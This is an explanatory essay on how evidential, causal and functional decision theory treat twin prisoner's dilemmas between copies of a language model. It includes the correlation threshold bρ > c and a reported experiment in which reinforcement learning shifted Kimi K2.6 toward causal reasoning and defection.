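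Evidential decision theory calculates expected value using P(s | a), the probability of the other player's choice given one's own, instead of P(s). If twins are certain to match, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so the theory recommends cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* objects that cooperating then only indicates a good outcome and doesn't produce it. It compares this to tossing a coin of unknown bias, where one toss is evidence about the next but doesn't influence it.

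Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function that both players compute. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. An agent who follows this theory chooses the output that would be best given that both players will act on it. She cooperates because both players cooperating is better for her than both defecting.

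Functional and evidential decision theory disagree when a correlation comes from something other than a shared decision computation. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory, in its simple form, advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion, and so of cancer. Causal and functional decision theory allow it. Under functional decision theory, this case differs from the twin case because the lesion doesn't compute the smoker's decision.

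Lewis's title refers to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expects the agent to leave the open one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, while the other two theories recommend taking only the closed one. Lewis argues that the prisoner's dilemma is the same problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction.

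### When the copies sample separately

Two instances with the same weights and prompt have the same probability θ of helping, but they can still choose differently. If an instance knows that θ is 0.7 and that the two choices are sampled independently, it should expect the other to help with probability 0.7, whatever it chooses itself. Helping is then a pure loss under both evidential and causal decision theory. If the instances share their random draws, they always make the same choice, and evidential decision theory recommends helping.

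An instance that doesn't know θ can learn something about it from its own choice. The threshold at which this makes helping worthwhile can be derived as follows. Let A_1 and A_2 be 1 for helping and 0 for not helping, and suppose the first instance initially gives both the same probability m of being 1, with m strictly between 0 and 1. The evidential value of helping, minus that of not helping, is

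b [P(A_2 = 1 | A_1 = 1) − P(A_2 = 1 | A_1 = 0)] − c

If C is the covariance of the two choices, both instances help with probability m² + C. Therefore

P(A_2 = 1 | A_1 = 1) = (m² + C)/m = m + C/m

P(A_2 = 1 | A_1 = 0) = (m − m² − C)/(1 − m) = m − C/(1 − m)

The first minus the second is C/m + C/(1 − m), which equals C/(m(1 − m)). Since m(1 − m) is the variance of each choice, this is the correlation ρ. Evidential reasoning therefore favours helping exactly when

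bρ > c

If the instance considers every value of θ equally likely, ρ is 1/3, as it was for the newcomer, so helping raises the expected score only if b is greater than 3c. With b = 2 and c = 1, helping lowers the expected score by a third of a point.

| What the instance believes about θ | ρ | Evidential reasoning favours helping if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows it exactly | 0 | Never |
| Uniform at first, then saw 97 earlier choices | 0.01 | b > 100c |
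| Uniform | 1/3 | b > 3c |
| Jeffreys prior | 1/2 | b > 2c |
| Either 0 or 1, but unsure which | 1 | b > c |

The Jeffreys prior is U-shaped, so values near 0 and 1 are more likely than values in the middle. The August 2026 post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* includes this case and a more general rule for games where the amount a player gives up by helping depends on what the other player does.

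Lewis's threshold is equivalent to ρ > c/b. He averages the probability that the players' choices match if one player cooperates and the probability that they match if she defects, which gives (1 + ρ)/2 in this notation. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree when this average exceeds (1 + c/b)/2. For $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005. An instance that starts from a uniform distribution would therefore have to see about 1,000 earlier choices before evidential reasoning stopped favouring cooperation. Lewis adds that the disagreement can disappear if both players are likely to choose at random.

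### The tickle defence

Some philosophers have argued that evidential decision theory doesn't really advise against smoking in the lesion case. If the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, someone who notices that desire already has evidence that she has the lesion, and whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence. This argument is called the tickle defence, after the noticeable desire, or "tickle".

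Ellery Eells extended this idea to other cases. Huttegger explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) that Eells assumed a common cause could affect a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows them, her act gives no further evidence about the common cause. In the causal graph, her beliefs and desires lie between the common cause and her act, so fixing them blocks the path.

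For example, suppose an instance thinks its weights are equally likely to make the model generous or selfish. Each instance's reasoning favours helping with probability 0.9 if the model is generous and 0.1 if it is selfish. Each instance then acts on its reasoning 95% of the time. Before the instance has reasoned, its choice and the other's have a correlation of 0.52, so evidential reasoning favours helping if b is greater than about 1.9c. Once its reasoning favours helping, it should expect the other to help with probability 0.79 whether or not it acts on that reasoning, so its choice is no longer evidence about the other's.

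However, an instance that takes this into account may change its mind, which gives it new evidence about what the other will do. Brian Skyrms modelled such deliberation in Newcomb's problem. In Huttegger's description of the model, the agent keeps leaning further towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential value. As she becomes surer of what she will do, her choice becomes weaker evidence about the prediction. An undecided agent therefore moves towards taking one box until the correlation is so small that the two options have equal value, and she stops there, still slightly undecided and with some correlation left. In the helping game, the corresponding point is where ρ has fallen to c/b.

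Huttegger argues that a rational agent has no reason to stop deliberating when the options tie, because she can still learn more about her own attitudes. In his model, the correlation shrinks until it disappears, and the agent ends up taking both boxes wherever she started. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* objects that deliberation might not lead to the right act even when the correlation disappears. But it accepts Eells's conclusion for problems in which the rational act is better whatever the other party does, as causal theorists say of defecting.

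### Does an instance know its own policy?

The defence requires a lot of self-knowledge. A main assumption of *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) is that a rational agent is fully, or fully enough, aware of her beliefs, desires and deliberation. An instance can read its own reasoning, but it can't learn from this how often other runs reach the same conclusion. The Kimi post compares this to guessing from introspection how often you play paper in rock-paper-scissors, an estimate you should raise each time you play it.

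In the last example, knowing its own reasoning was enough for the instance because the weights affected its choice only through that reasoning. Suppose instead that a generous model always acts on its reasoning, while a selfish one backs out half the time when its reasoning favours helping. An instance whose reasoning favours helping should then expect the other to help with probability 0.86 if it follows through and 0.05 if it backs out. Its choice is strong evidence even when it knows its own reasoning, and evidential reasoning favours helping if b is greater than about 1.24c.

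An evaluator could tell the instance how often earlier runs helped. But this changes the prompt, so the earlier rate might no longer apply. Even an instance with access to its weights would have to work out how a model with those weights would respond to the prompt.

### Choosing the shared policy

For functional decision theory, the instance's uncertainty about θ matters less, because the shared policy is itself what the instance is choosing. One way to apply this to sampled answers is to treat θ as the choice. If both instances help with probability θ, each has an expected score of

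θb − θc = θ(b − c)

which is highest when θ is 1. This reasoning recommends always helping, even with separate random numbers. It doesn't rely on a correlation, since two instances that always help have none.

With other payoffs, the best shared policy can be random. Suppose two cooperators score 1 each, two defectors score 0, and a lone defector scores 10 while the cooperator loses 1. If each instance independently cooperates with probability θ, its expected score is 9θ − 8θ², which is highest at θ = 9/16. At that probability, each instance averages about 2.5, compared with 1 if both always cooperate.

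Under causal decision theory, an instance evaluates its choice by changing Y_1 in the equation Y_i = f(W, X_i, U_i) while holding Y_2 fixed. Under evidential decision theory, it treats Y_1 as evidence about the weights, and therefore about Y_2. Under functional decision theory, it changes f for the prompt that both instances share, which changes both outputs.

The objection to the functional view is that f is already fixed. If the weights give a 0.7 probability of helping, supposing that they give 1 is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 has a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and call this the main drawback of functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory. They don't analyze separate random draws in detail, saying only that if an agent is nondeterministic, the dependence is weaker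 but doesn't disappear. A causal theorist can reply that an instance controls only its own output and can't change another instance's probability of helping.

### Training Kimi in twin prisoner's dilemmas

The Kimi post reports an experiment on how training with reinforcement learning affects these choices in Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In reinforcement learning, a program grades a model's answers and adjusts the model's weights to make highly graded answers more likely.

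The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot game with another instance that had the same weights and prompt. In one game, two market stalls each had to decide whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, two instances each wrote a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating. Each player scored 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 point, and the defector gained 2 in some games and 10 in others.

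At each of the 70 training steps, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. Each answer's grade was its average score against the other 15, and training reinforced the answer according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average.

All 16 answers were drawn separately from the same θ, so within a group, one choice carried no information about the others. Suppose 90% of the answers cooperate and a lone defector gains 2 points. In a large group, cooperating earns 0.8 on average and defecting earns 1.8. Defecting scores above the group's average of 0.9, so training makes it more likely, even though the average score falls to 0 once every answer defects. According to a reader's comment on the post, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.001.

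According to a similar explanation in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ordinary reinforcement learning favours causal reasoning because random draws leave each act uncorrelated with its surroundings once the policy is fixed. If the two players instead shared every draw, they would always make the same choice. Cooperating would then earn 1 and defecting 0, so the same kind of training should favour cooperation.

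In sample answers to the market-stall prompt, Kimi held its price at steps 1 and 35, arguing that its copy would do the same. At step 70 it slashed the price, arguing that this was better whatever the copy did.

Kimi's stated views also changed after training. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it chose causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On 130 DTBench questions about decision theory, Kimi switched 24 answers from one that only evidential decision theory supports to one that only causal decision theory supports, and switched 2 the other way. Only three of those 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and seven involved a predictor, so the change extended beyond the kind of game used in training.

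The change in Kimi's statements is better evidence of a shift towards causal decision theory than its defections are. With a gain of 2 for a lone defector, evidential reasoning from a uniform prior also leads to defection. With a gain of 10, an instance that initially gives cooperation a probability of 1/2 should cooperate on evidential grounds only if ρ exceeds 5/6. Several prompts also included a statement that the instance's choice had no direct causal effect on its copy's, which may have encouraged causal reasoning.

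Training might also have made Kimi more selfish in general. *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans) found that a model trained on repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a cooperative opponent became more selfish in other tasks. But selfishness alone wouldn't explain Kimi's changed answers about predictors, since taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem harms no one else.

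Kimi's answers after training also depended on the wording of the question. When asked 20 times whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it never answered yes before training and answered yes 18 times after training. But when asked whether LessWrong, a forum where cooperation is the popular answer, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it never answered yes before or after training.

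The researchers say the experiment shows only that such an effect is possible. They designed a very simple environment to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies train their models on games like these, and expect the pressure towards causal reasoning to be weaker and noisier in more general training with several instances. They don't know how large the effect would be in such training, and note that other training might easily override it. A reply to a comment on the post points out that rewarding the instances for their combined score would favour mutual cooperation over one-sided defection in standard versions of the game.
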